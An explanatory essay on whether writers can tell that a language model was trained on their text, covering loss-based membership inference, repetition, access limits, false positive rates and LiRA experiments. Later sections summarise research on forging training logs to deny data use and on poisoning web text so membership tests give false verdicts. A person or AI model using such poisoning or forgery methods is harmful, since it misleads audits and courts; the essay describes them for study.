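# Can a writer tell whether a language model was trained on their writing?

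## What it means for a model to be trained on someone's writing

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing by people and, increasingly, by other models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic gather that writing from the public web, third-party datasets and the users of their own products. Anyone who has kept a blog, answered questions on a forum or published an article may have contributed without knowing. Some of these writers want to know whether a particular model learned from them, and a few feel sure it did because its prose sounds like their own.

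Their worry raises three questions: how each kind of evidence works and how well it has done in experiments, what a writer can justifiably conclude from a positive or negative result, and what the answers mean for the rules on consent, opting out and disclosure. All three depend on what happens to a text during training.

### Learning by predicting the next word

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." A new model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure compares it with the word that came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word a little more probable next time. The model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The procedure repeats this across all the training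 text.

That long first pass is called pretraining. In post-training, the company keeps adjusting the same weights, using example answers, people's ratings and sometimes users' conversations, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two stages in that order. It also gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The pretraining data should contain nothing from after that date, so a blog post from August 2026 is very unlikely to be in it.

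Loss measures how badly the guessing went. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the average:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave the right word one chance in a hundred, the word adds 4.6. So a text that surprises the model has a high loss, and training consists of pushing the loss down on the training text. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.)

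If training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, an unusually low loss on a particular post hints that the post was used in training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied membership inference, the problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. A text that was in the training data is called a member, and any other text is a non-member.

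The main reason for caution, according to the same paper, is that a useful model generalises, meaning it also predicts well on text it wasn't trained on. A model trained on ten thousand gardening blogs will predict a new gardening blog rather well too, so a low loss on that blog is not evidence that it was in the training data.

### Scoring a test on ten posts

Suppose a blogger has ten posts. Five were in a model's training data and five were not, and for once somebody knows which. The model's loss on each comes out like this (the numbers are invented):

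| Posts | Loss on each |
|---|---|
| Five members | 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 |
| Five non-members | 2.5, 2.8, 2.9, 3.2, 3.5 |

Members tend to have lower losses, but the two rows overlap because some posts are more predictable than others. A tester therefore has to pick a cut-off. If the test flags every post with a loss below 2.7, it correctly flags three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members (the one at 2.5), a false positive rate of 20%. A stricter cut-off of 2.45 reduces the false positive rate to zero but also reduces the true positive rate to 40%.

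Each cut-off gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often summarize them all with one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Here, the member has the lower loss in 17 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 17/25, or 0.68. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

### Why repetition strengthens memory

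A thousand-word post is roughly 1,300 tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, so the post makes up less than one part in seven billion. The post shifts the model's weights slightly, once, and then trillions of other tokens shift them in other directions. A passage that appears sixty times in the data shifts the weights the same way each time.

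Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured how much this matters. They trained models on up to 500 billion tokens of web text, after slipping in short passages from obscure public-domain books. Chance decided whether a given passage went in zero, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so nothing except the number of copies separated members from non-members. They then ran the loss test on their largest model, which has 8 billion weights:

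| Copies in the training data | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

For passages that appeared only once in the training data, the best of the four tests tried on them scored 0.545, barely better than chance. The model was still trained on those passages, even though the tests could hardly detect it.

Three more findings bear on an ordinary blogger. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. Larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the smaller models had not memorised them by the end. Commercial models have far more training data than the Hubble models and, very probably, far more weights. The extra data should weaken the trace of a text and the extra weights should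 strengthen it, so the table's results can't be applied directly to GPT-6 Astra. I would still not expect a single copy to be easy to detect there, since detection was already close to chance in the experiment.

Getting a model to reproduce text word for word is harder still. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, repeated book excerpts between 1 and 128 times in a corpus of about 103 billion tokens. They gave an ordinarily trained model 100 tokens from an excerpt and measured the probability it assigned to the exact next 32. That probability reached one in a thousand for only about 1% of the stretches they tested. Much of the reason was that recall was worse for excerpts repeated less often and for tests that started in the middle of a passage rather than at the beginning.

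An older paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), also found that models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times, and that the share of strings they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to 900. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the effect of repetition is the most widely corroborated result in this literature.

These results also qualify OpenAI's statement that its models do not store copies of their training data. The statement is right in that the weights contain no file with the post in it, but weights that have shifted the same way hundreds of times can be enough to rebuild a passage.

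### Five senses of "trained on"

Ilse Brandt, an invented blogger who writes about the accordions she repairs, wants to know whether a particular model was "trained on her writing". That phrase can mean at least five things.

In the narrowest sense, a model was trained on Ilse's writing if her own page, as she published it, was in the training data. Since her site opened, she has used robots.txt, the standard file of instructions for crawlers, to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to respect such instructions. If GPTBot did so and no other dataset included the page, the model was not trained on her writing in this sense.

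But a hobby site copied Ilse's best-known post, changed the title and cut a paragraph, and the crawler took that page. So the model did train on nearly every sentence of the post, in a document that Ilse never published. OpenAI and Anthropic both report removing duplicates, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists near-duplicate documents among the things that remain after even aggressive cleaning.

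Near copies also reinforce each other. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token sequences in books and then trained an existing small model further on those books. A membership test had an AUC of 0.59 with one copy of a sequence and 0.90 with ten identical copies. When the other nine copies each differed from the original in four tokens, the AUC was still 0.87, and with about a third of their tokens changed it was 0.68. So a loss test on Ilse's original post could come out positive because of the hobby site's version, and the test cannot show which page the trace came from.

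One joke of hers, about bellows and mothers-in-law, has been quoted in several hundred forum threads. That one sentence has probably influenced the model more than everything else she wrote combined. If the model finishes the joke perfectly, she learns that the joke is popular, but almost nothing about whether the model was trained on her blog.

In the fourth sense, the model was trained on text about her. A local newspaper ran a profile of her and a trade association published her biography, so the model can name her town and speciality without having trained on anything she wrote. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this by training models on many differently worded versions of invented people's biographies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated often, their larger model was better at recalling details from a name alone after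 training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. A model's knowledge about a writer is therefore poor evidence that it was trained on her own writing.

Finally, Ilse pastes unpublished drafts into ChatGPT and asks for comments. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on conversations in its products for individuals unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or its programming interface.

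According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic trains on chats from its consumer products when the user allows it. It may also use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train models that help enforce its rules, and it may train on conversations that users send in as feedback. Such material suits post-training, though OpenAI does not say at which stage it is used. So a draft that has never been on the web may have shaped the model, even though the published posts, in the strict sense, did not. If Ilse never changed the setting, the model may have been trained on her chats, and nothing on her public site would show whether it was.

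### Forms of access

Which tests a person can run depends on how much of the model they can reach. Documentary evidence, such as a published dataset or a court filing, needs no access to the model at all. The other kinds of evidence do:

| Access | What the person gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat window | Replies, possibly mixed with web search results and memories of earlier chats | Trying to draw out a text word for word; asking who wrote a new text; noticing a familiar style |
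| Programming interface without word probabilities | The same replies in bulk, with search and memory under the person's control | The same tests, repeated often enough to count successes |
| Programming interface with word probabilities | The probability of each word, ideally including words the person supplies | Loss tests on one text or many; checks for canaries (random strings planted before publication) |
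| Downloadable weights | The whole model, on the person's own computer | All of the above on a fixed model, plus inspection of its internals |

The first row can be misleading. If the chat product searches the web, it may quote Ilse's blog because it has just fetched the page, whether or not the model was trained on it.

The test in the third row uses the loss on a post, which can be computed only from the probability of the post's own words. An interface that gives probabilities only for the words the model writes in reply is not enough. Stronger versions of the test also need a reference model for comparison, trained with or without the text in question. A good reference model has to resemble the target closely, which makes the test harder to run.

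Research papers define access to a model in slightly different ways, which can mislead readers. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, define "black-box" access as sending queries and seeing the results, along with the loss and anything else that can be derived from them. Their "grey-box" tester also has some of the training data or knows its structure. Their "white-box" tester has everything, including the full training set, which they note leaves nothing to infer. Shokri and colleagues' black box likewise returned probabilities. So a test that a paper calls black-box may still be out of reach for somebody typing into a chat window.

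Paying developers may not be able to run the loss test either. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted the error message to expect from much of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the word probabilities). Anthropic ignores the same request, according to its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library. Without these numbers, an outsider cannot run the ordinary loss test on a company's model, however many of their own posts they have.

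## What a reliable test would have to show

Suppose a company's interface did return word probabilities, and Ilse Brandt found that its model had a very low loss on her post about reed tuning. She would still need to know what the loss would have been if the company had trained the same model without that post. If it would have been just as low, her finding is not evidence that the model was trained on the post.

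*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that nobody outside the company that trained a model can find out how often a membership test would wrongly flag writing the model wasn't trained on, so such a test can't convince a third party such as a judge.

### The comparison nobody can make

The paper treats membership inference as a hypothesis test, which measures how often the evidence would turn up if a default explanation, the null hypothesis, were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text $x$. To make this precise, the paper describes a hypothetical developer who collects a dataset that includes $x$, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete $x$ before training. Deleting $x$ leaves a dataset $D_0$.

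The evidence is some number $T(f,x)$ computed from the model $f$ and the text, such as the loss. The tester flags the text if that number falls in a region $S$ chosen beforehand, such as "below 2.7". The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\right]$$

In this formula, the text stays fixed and the model varies. To measure the rate directly, a tester would train many models on $D_0$, each with its own random start, and count how often the test flags $x$. Researchers do this with small models whose training they control, and Zhang and colleagues don't object to membership tests there. With a commercial model, an outsider doesn't know what else is in $D_0$ or how the company trained on it, and couldn't afford the training runs.

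Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built a version of the missing comparison for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with a billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data, their exact order and intermediate versions of the model. The researchers re-ran a 50-billion-token stage near the end of training and swapped in 7,814 documents. Each document had a partner of similar source, length and difficulty, and they chose at random which of the two to include. The institute's own run, identical except at the swapped positions, showed how the model behaved without the added documents.

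In 85% of 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the inserted document's loss improved more than its held-out partner's, so a single exposure does leave a trace. But when the researchers scored each document by the difference between the two models, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the partners, they caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The partners' losses had also moved, by amounts that varied widely between documents, which hid most of the individual traces. Even a tester who could make the comparison that Zhang and colleagues call impossible would usually be unable to reach a verdict on a single text.

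The test kept 92% of its advantage over guessing when the comparison model was another official run, trained on the same data in a different order, so the match didn't have to be exact. But the comparison model needed almost the same training data, which nobody outside a closed lab has.

### What a positive result is worth

An example shows how much the false positive rate matters. Suppose a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, which is slightly better than the 3.8% above, and Ilse thinks it equally likely that her post was or wasn't in the training data.

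If half of 2,000 posts in the same position as the writer's are members, and the test flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 10 of the 1,000 non-members, then 50 of the 60 flagged posts are members. A positive result therefore raises the probability that her post is a member from 50% to about 83%. The test misses 95% of members, so 950 of the 1,940 posts it doesn't flag are members, and a negative result lowers the probability only to 49%.

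Now suppose the real false positive rate is 5%. The test flags 50 members and 50 non-members, and a positive result leaves her at exactly 50%. The general rule is that a positive result multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after a positive result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

With a false positive rate of 1% the ratio is 5, and with 5% it is 1. The starting odds matter as well:

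| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | After a positive result, if the real false positive rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 49% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

The starting probability has to come from outside the test, such as from whether the company's crawler visited her site. It can be very low. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 79% of the documents their test flags would be in the training data if half the candidates were, 17% if one in twenty were, and 0.8% if one in five hundred were.

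A person who tests many posts runs into the same problem. If Ilse runs the test on a hundred posts and none of them was in the training data, she should still expect about one positive. If she then shows people only that one, it will look like evidence.

All these figures assume the 1% is correct. A writer's figure of 83% therefore depends on a guess about how the model would have behaved under different training.

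### One model, many texts

The formula for the false positive rate calls for one text and many models, but testers usually have only one model. They instead run the test on many texts that the model can't have been trained on. The share that the test flags is the 1% they report.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that a test's false positive rate measured on other texts can be far from its true rate for a particular text $x$. In the example, a model trained without $x$ has a loss on $x$ of either 0 or 1, each with probability one half, depending on the randomness of training. Its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A tester who flags any text with a loss below 0.5 never wrongly flags the other texts, and so reports a false positive rate of zero. The true rate for $x$ is one half.

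To get texts that a model was not trained on, researchers most often use text published after the model's knowledge cutoff. But newer text also differs from older text in ways unrelated to whether the model was trained on it, a problem called distribution shift. To illustrate the practice, Zhang and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from before 2017, as members (texts in the training data), with passages from after the start of 2023, as non-members. One of the newer passages concerns the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023. A model whose training data ends earlier will assign that passage a lower probability than an old passage about a 2014 hurricane, even if neither was in its training data. Das and colleagues found that on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers with no access to the model separated "members" from "non-members" better than the best reported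 membership tests did.

The OLMo experiment shows how large the error can be. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. Even arXiv papers that the researchers had *not* inserted became easier for the model to predict, with the loss falling by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. So comparing arXiv papers with another kind of text would mostly measure the effect of training on similar papers. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers the model hadn't trained on with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, their test classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers wouldn't have helped, since they would all have the same bias.

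Another option is to compare **texts from just either side of the cutoff**. Meeus and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, compared arXiv papers from the month before the cutoff of a model called OpenLLaMA with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart, so this method does deal with the shift, but it leaves very little text to test. For a model with a cutoff of June 2026, Ilse could test what she posted in about May 2026, but not her posts from the ten years before that.

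Those recent posts are also the least likely to show that the model was trained on her writing. The company may have crawled her site a year before the cutoff and collected the older posts but not the ones from May. A post that is only weeks old has also had little time to be copied around the web, and repetition makes a text detectable. Posts from after the cutoff may be in the training data too, because developers sometimes update a model without changing the stated date. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be more recent than the official cutoff.

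### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

The third substitute is **unpublished drafts**. Maini and colleagues proposed that an author could treat the published version of a text as a random pick from several drafts and keep the others unpublished. If the model has a much lower loss on the published version than on the drafts, that looks like evidence of training, and drafts written by the same person in the same week shouldn't introduce a distribution shift.

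One weakness is that the published version is usually the most polished draft, and a model may predict polished prose better whether or not it was trained on that draft. Zhang and colleagues think another weakness is much more serious, and they explain it with a thought experiment.

If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list before publishing the first book, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone* would have been equally likely to be published. According to UK statistics, Leo and Osborne are as common as Harry and Potter. The unpublished version would be a nearly ideal held-out draft, because it would differ from the published book only in a name chosen by chance.

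Suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data and uses only openly licensed text such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis, that the model was not trained on the books, is then true. Somebody compares the model's loss on the published text with its loss on a copy that replaces every "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne". The published text will almost certainly have the lower loss, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. A wider crawl would add reviews, news stories and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The test would therefore give a false positive.

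Publishing a text makes it available and also changes what other people write, so a fair comparison has to account for both effects. For the Harry Potter books, it would have to replace "Harry" with "Leo" everywhere on the web, undo the books' influence on popular culture (Zhang and colleagues mention the names parents give babies), and then retrain the model on that alternative internet.

Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could summarise the books after training only on pages about them.

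Ilse's accordion posts haven't influenced other people the way Rowling's books have, so this objection is weaker for her. But it applies in full to her much-quoted joke. A positive result for the joke is correct if she is asking whether her words reached the model by any route, but not if she is asking about her own page. The Harry Potter test fails under both readings, because the developer in the example removed every excerpt and the model learned from other people's sentences.

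A canary, which is a random string the author adds to their text, avoids the objection if the author hides it where no human reader will notice it. The author was equally likely to choose any of the strings it is compared with, and nobody quotes the canary.

### The case for held-out text

Researchers who still calibrate their tests on known unseen texts mostly accept that they can't rigorously test a single document, and change what they claim. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accept this limit for large models. They aim to list the texts in a large set of candidates that a model was probably trained on, and to control what share of the list is wrong.

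A test with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. For example, an auditor might check a million texts, 1,000 of which were in the training data, using a test with an 80% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, which would be excellent by the standards of this field. The test would flag 800 texts that were in the training data and about 999 that were not, so more than half of the flagged texts would be false positives.

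Their method gives each candidate a score, such as its loss, and ranks it against texts that the model can't have been trained on:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen texts scoring as low or lower}}{1 + \text{number of unseen texts}}$$

If Ilse has 99 unseen posts and one of them has a loss as low as the candidate's, then $p$ is 2/100, or 0.02. The method also estimates what share of the pile are members and uses that estimate to scale the $p$ values. A standard statistical procedure then sets a stricter cut-off when few candidates have small $p$ values. In a test on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, with a model of 1.4 billion weights, the target was a list with at most 5% errors. The method's list had 4.9% errors, and a rival method's had 13%.

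This reasonably answers the toy example with the coin-flip loss. If the model happens to predict one unseen text unusually well, that text is one of the 5% of errors the auditor has already agreed to accept. But limiting errors this way can leave most members undetected. With a 20-billion-weight model, a tolerated error share of 10% and perplexity as the score, the method identified fewer than 2% of them.

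This doesn't solve the distribution shift, because the guarantee assumes that the unseen texts and the candidates come from the same distribution. The experiments met that assumption by design. The researchers split each benchmark at random and calibrated on the non-members from one half, so the non-members in the other half were of the same kind. Ilse's candidates are her old posts, but the unseen texts she can be sure of are her new ones. She would need a set of old posts that she knows the company never used, and if she could identify those, she would have little need for the test. Liu and colleagues suggest private documents as another source of unseen text, but these have the same problem as drafts. The method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also judges candidates by how well they conform to known non-members, so it needs a good supply of them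 too.

If suitable unseen texts don't exist, it may be possible to generate them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes attempts to have a language model write texts that match the suspect ones, for use in tests that pool many documents. Several approaches failed because a classifier could still tell the generated texts from the originals. The final method splits each suspect text in two, has a model write a new ending, and compares the new endings with the real ones. It still needed a separate calibration step to account for the difference between human and machine endings.

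None of this makes the single-text test reliable, but the objection is weaker in some cases than in others. Someone with a close comparison model and well-matched unseen texts can keep the error small, and the OLMo experiment confirms that matching matters most. A writer testing a closed commercial model has neither the comparison model nor the matched texts.

### Denying a true claim

A developer might be able to rebut even a correct claim that a text was in a model's training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) proposes a method for rebutting such claims, called a proof of repudiation.

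Models are trained in small batches, and a developer can keep a log that records each batch and the weights after it. Anyone with the log can repeat the steps and check that they lead to the final model. To deny having used an item, the developer replaces each batch in the log that contains it with a batch that doesn't, but that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The altered log then appears to show that the developer could have reached the same model without the item. Kong and colleagues produced valid denials for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items because no other batch had a similar effect.

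Later work makes the trick look much less threatening. Repeating a training step on different hardware never gives exactly the same weights, so a checker has to allow for a small discrepancy. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this discrepancy and found that existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a checker who knows the normal level of noise would spot.

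In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show that for smooth models, the volume of data points that could stand in for a given one is at most on the order of $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $\epsilon$ is the mismatch the checker tolerates, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 10, reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold shrinks the bound 100,000-fold. A forger would have to use very strange data, which a statistical check of the batches could detect.

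Nobody in this exchange forged the log of a large language model. The biggest network that Kong and colleagues attacked had under six million weights. The method also requires the owner to hand over a training log, and a company willing to show a genuine log could answer Ilse's question without any test.

### Planting a false one

Poisoning is the more awkward problem because it needs no cooperation from the company. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an honest developer who trains on web text but carefully excludes everything related to the new Larry Lobster novels. A disgruntled author then publishes text online that falls outside the agreed definition of a copy but still makes a membership test come out positive, and sues.

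The definition of membership is deliberately generous, to answer the complaint that exact matching is too narrow. Under one version, a text counts as a member if anything in the training data shares a run of seven tokens with it. To create a false positive, the attacker starts with a text that shares such a run with the target and swaps tokens until it no longer does, choosing swaps that keep the model's internal response to the text close to its response to the target. Training on the result lowers the loss on the target, even though the target is still a non-member. To create a false negative, the attacker edits an unrelated text until it shares just enough with the target to make the target a member, while teaching the model almost nothing about the target.

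The researchers tried this while fine-tuning (further training) a model of 6.9 billion weights on about 100,000 texts. They planted one text for each member and ten for each non-member. The best of their five tests, which uses a reference model, had an AUC of 0.647 on clean data and 0.089 after the poisoning, which means it usually ranked non-members above members. Pooling the scores of many texts didn't help, because the pooled test then classified members as non-members, and non-members as members, with high confidence.

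They also prove that this is partly unavoidable. The sum of a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on poisoned data can't exceed a measure of how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the real ones. If the imitation is nearly perfect, the better a test does on clean data, the worse it does on poisoned data.

The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where a planted text is one of a hundred thousand. In pretraining, the same text would be a few hundred tokens among trillions. Wei and colleagues could barely detect passages that they had inserted four times into 500 billion tokens, so ten planted texts would probably barely change a commercial model's loss on Ilse's post. An attacker would need to publish many more, and could do so.

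## Experiments that test one text at a time

A model's loss on a text is by itself weak evidence of whether the model trained on that text, because ordinary prose has a low loss either way. More elaborate tests try to correct for how predictable the prose is and isolate the effect of training.

### Correcting for easy text

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain loss with four corrected versions.

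The **zlib test** divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after compression with the program zlib. Repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it, but it also compresses well, so the division partly corrects for its low loss.

The **neighbourhood test** makes many slightly altered copies of the text and subtracts their average loss from the original's. If a model predicts Ilse's exact wording much better than versions that differ by a word or two, her wording may have been in its training data.

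**Min-K%** averages the loss over only the hardest tokens in a text. Suppose Ilse writes a ten-token sentence in which eight tokens have a loss of 0.2 each and two rare ones, from the name of an accordion, have losses of 4 and 6. Training on the sentence might lower the two rare tokens to 3 and 5 and leave the others alone, since the model could already predict them. The average loss over the whole sentence would then fall by only 0.2, from 1.16 to 0.96. With K set to 20, Min-K% averages just the two rare tokens, so its score falls by 1, from 5 to 4. A later variant, Min-K%++, also compares each token's probability with those of all the other tokens the model could have chosen at that point.

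The **reference test** subtracts a second model's loss on a text from the tested model's loss on it. If both models predict the text equally well, the text is probably just easy to predict. The second model should have learned from similar writing but not from this text. That is hard to arrange because developers crawl the same web. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly.

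### Near-chance results on the Pile

Duan and colleagues ran all five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text whose creators had held some documents back for testing. The researchers could therefore take members from the training part and non-members from the held-back part of the same sources. They removed leftover duplicates and cut each text to at most 200 words. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-weight model:

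| Test | Hacker News (a technology forum) | General web pages | The whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.513 |
| zlib | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| Min-K% | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Reference model | 0.565 | 0.582 | 0.558 |

No test reached an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub, where the best result was 0.717. On forum posts and general web pages, the parts of the Pile most like a personal blog, the tests did little better than guessing.

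Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that language models are usually trained on a huge dataset for only about one pass, which leaves little memory of any one text. The other is that the category "non-member" is blurry for ordinary prose. For each held-back text, they measured the share of its seven-word runs that also occurred somewhere in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 39.3% for scientific papers on arXiv. So a model may have learned from a third of a text that was, strictly, not in its training data.

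They also altered a few words in texts that *were* members. The tests then classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they classified real non-members. If Ilse has revised her post since publishing it, she should test the wording that was online when the crawler copied the page.

These results leave it unclear whether the tests were weak or there was little to detect. All five tests use either a single model alone or a single model with a poorly matched reference. Running the best test known, with every advantage an outsider lacks, would settle the question.

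### The likelihood ratio attack

That test is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half of them trained on any given text $x$ and half did not. The tester measures the loss on $x$ in every reference model and fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the losses from models that didn't. The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the loss that the target model (the one under test) gives to $x$:

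$$\text{LiRA}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{loss}(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{loss}(x))}$$

Suppose 64 reference models trained on Ilse's post and have an average loss on it of 2.76, while 64 others have an average of 2.80. Both groups vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.74, the ratio is about 1.9. That would move somebody who began at 50% to 65%. If the loss is 2.78, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the test says nothing at all. (These numbers are invented, but an effect smaller than the noise is typical of text that a model met once.)

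LiRA handles easy text better than a single reference model does, because it estimates how easy the text is from models known not to have trained on it. It also comes close to the comparison that Zhang and colleagues consider out of reach for commercial models, but it requires a great deal of computing.

### Over 4,000 reference models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million documents from C4, a public collection of web pages. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of documents (the members) and held out the other half (the non-members), so differences in date or subject could not help the test.

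They first worked out how many reference models they needed, using a target model with 140 million weights. With four reference models, LiRA had an AUC of 0.594, and a rival method suited to using few reference models had 0.643. LiRA had the higher AUC once there were more than 16. Going from 128 to 256 improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%, so they settled on 128.

Then they attacked models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over the data and 20 tokens of text for each weight:

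| Weights in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

No model reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same score at every size, since the amount of data grew in proportion to the model, and they don't have a firm explanation for the jumps. They suggest that chance differences between training runs may be responsible, and that 20 tokens per weight may not be the right ratio. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to test. So the table isn't evidence that large models are safe from membership tests, and it can't be extended to a commercial model with a thousand times as many weights.

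A writer with one post needs a cut-off that almost never flags a text the model wasn't trained on. True positive rates at such strict cut-offs were just as uneven. They rose with model size from 10 million to 302 million weights, then dropped sharply at 489 million. These rates depend on few texts, so small differences between training runs can change them a lot. In one group of runs, the AUC was about the same for every target model, but the test failed badly against one of them at low false positive rates.

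The test worked much better when models trained on the same text more than once. One model with 44 million weights trained on a full dataset once and another trained on half of it twice, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through 7 million documents. With about 500,000 documents, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the test was nearly perfect after thirteen.

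So LiRA works when training has left a detectable trace. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of copies of a passage. This suggests that weak results on text seen once come mostly from the training, not from a lack of better tests. Hayes and colleagues treat LiRA's results as an upper limit on what tests that need less computation could achieve in the same setting.

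### Correct verdicts that are partly luck

The final version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* adds an experiment that matters more to an individual than the averages do. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same 500,000 or so documents, changing only the random order. They then ran LiRA against each of the 127 models, using the same set of reference models each time. The AUC stayed at about 0.752, give or take 0.007.

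The verdicts on individual documents varied a lot across the 127 runs. With the cut-off set for a 2% false positive rate, 18.4% of members had verdicts that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that the test flagged each of them in 52 to 75 runs. Nearly 40% of members had unstable verdicts by a looser standard, which counted any document flagged in 35 to 92 runs.

Even at a much stricter cut-off, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the *correct* positive verdicts still behaved like coin flips, and 42% were unstable by the looser standard. Suppose Ilse's post was in the training data and the test correctly flags it. If the company had trained on the same data in another order, the test might well have missed it. The correct verdict would be partly luck, and with only one model to test, she couldn't check how stable it was.

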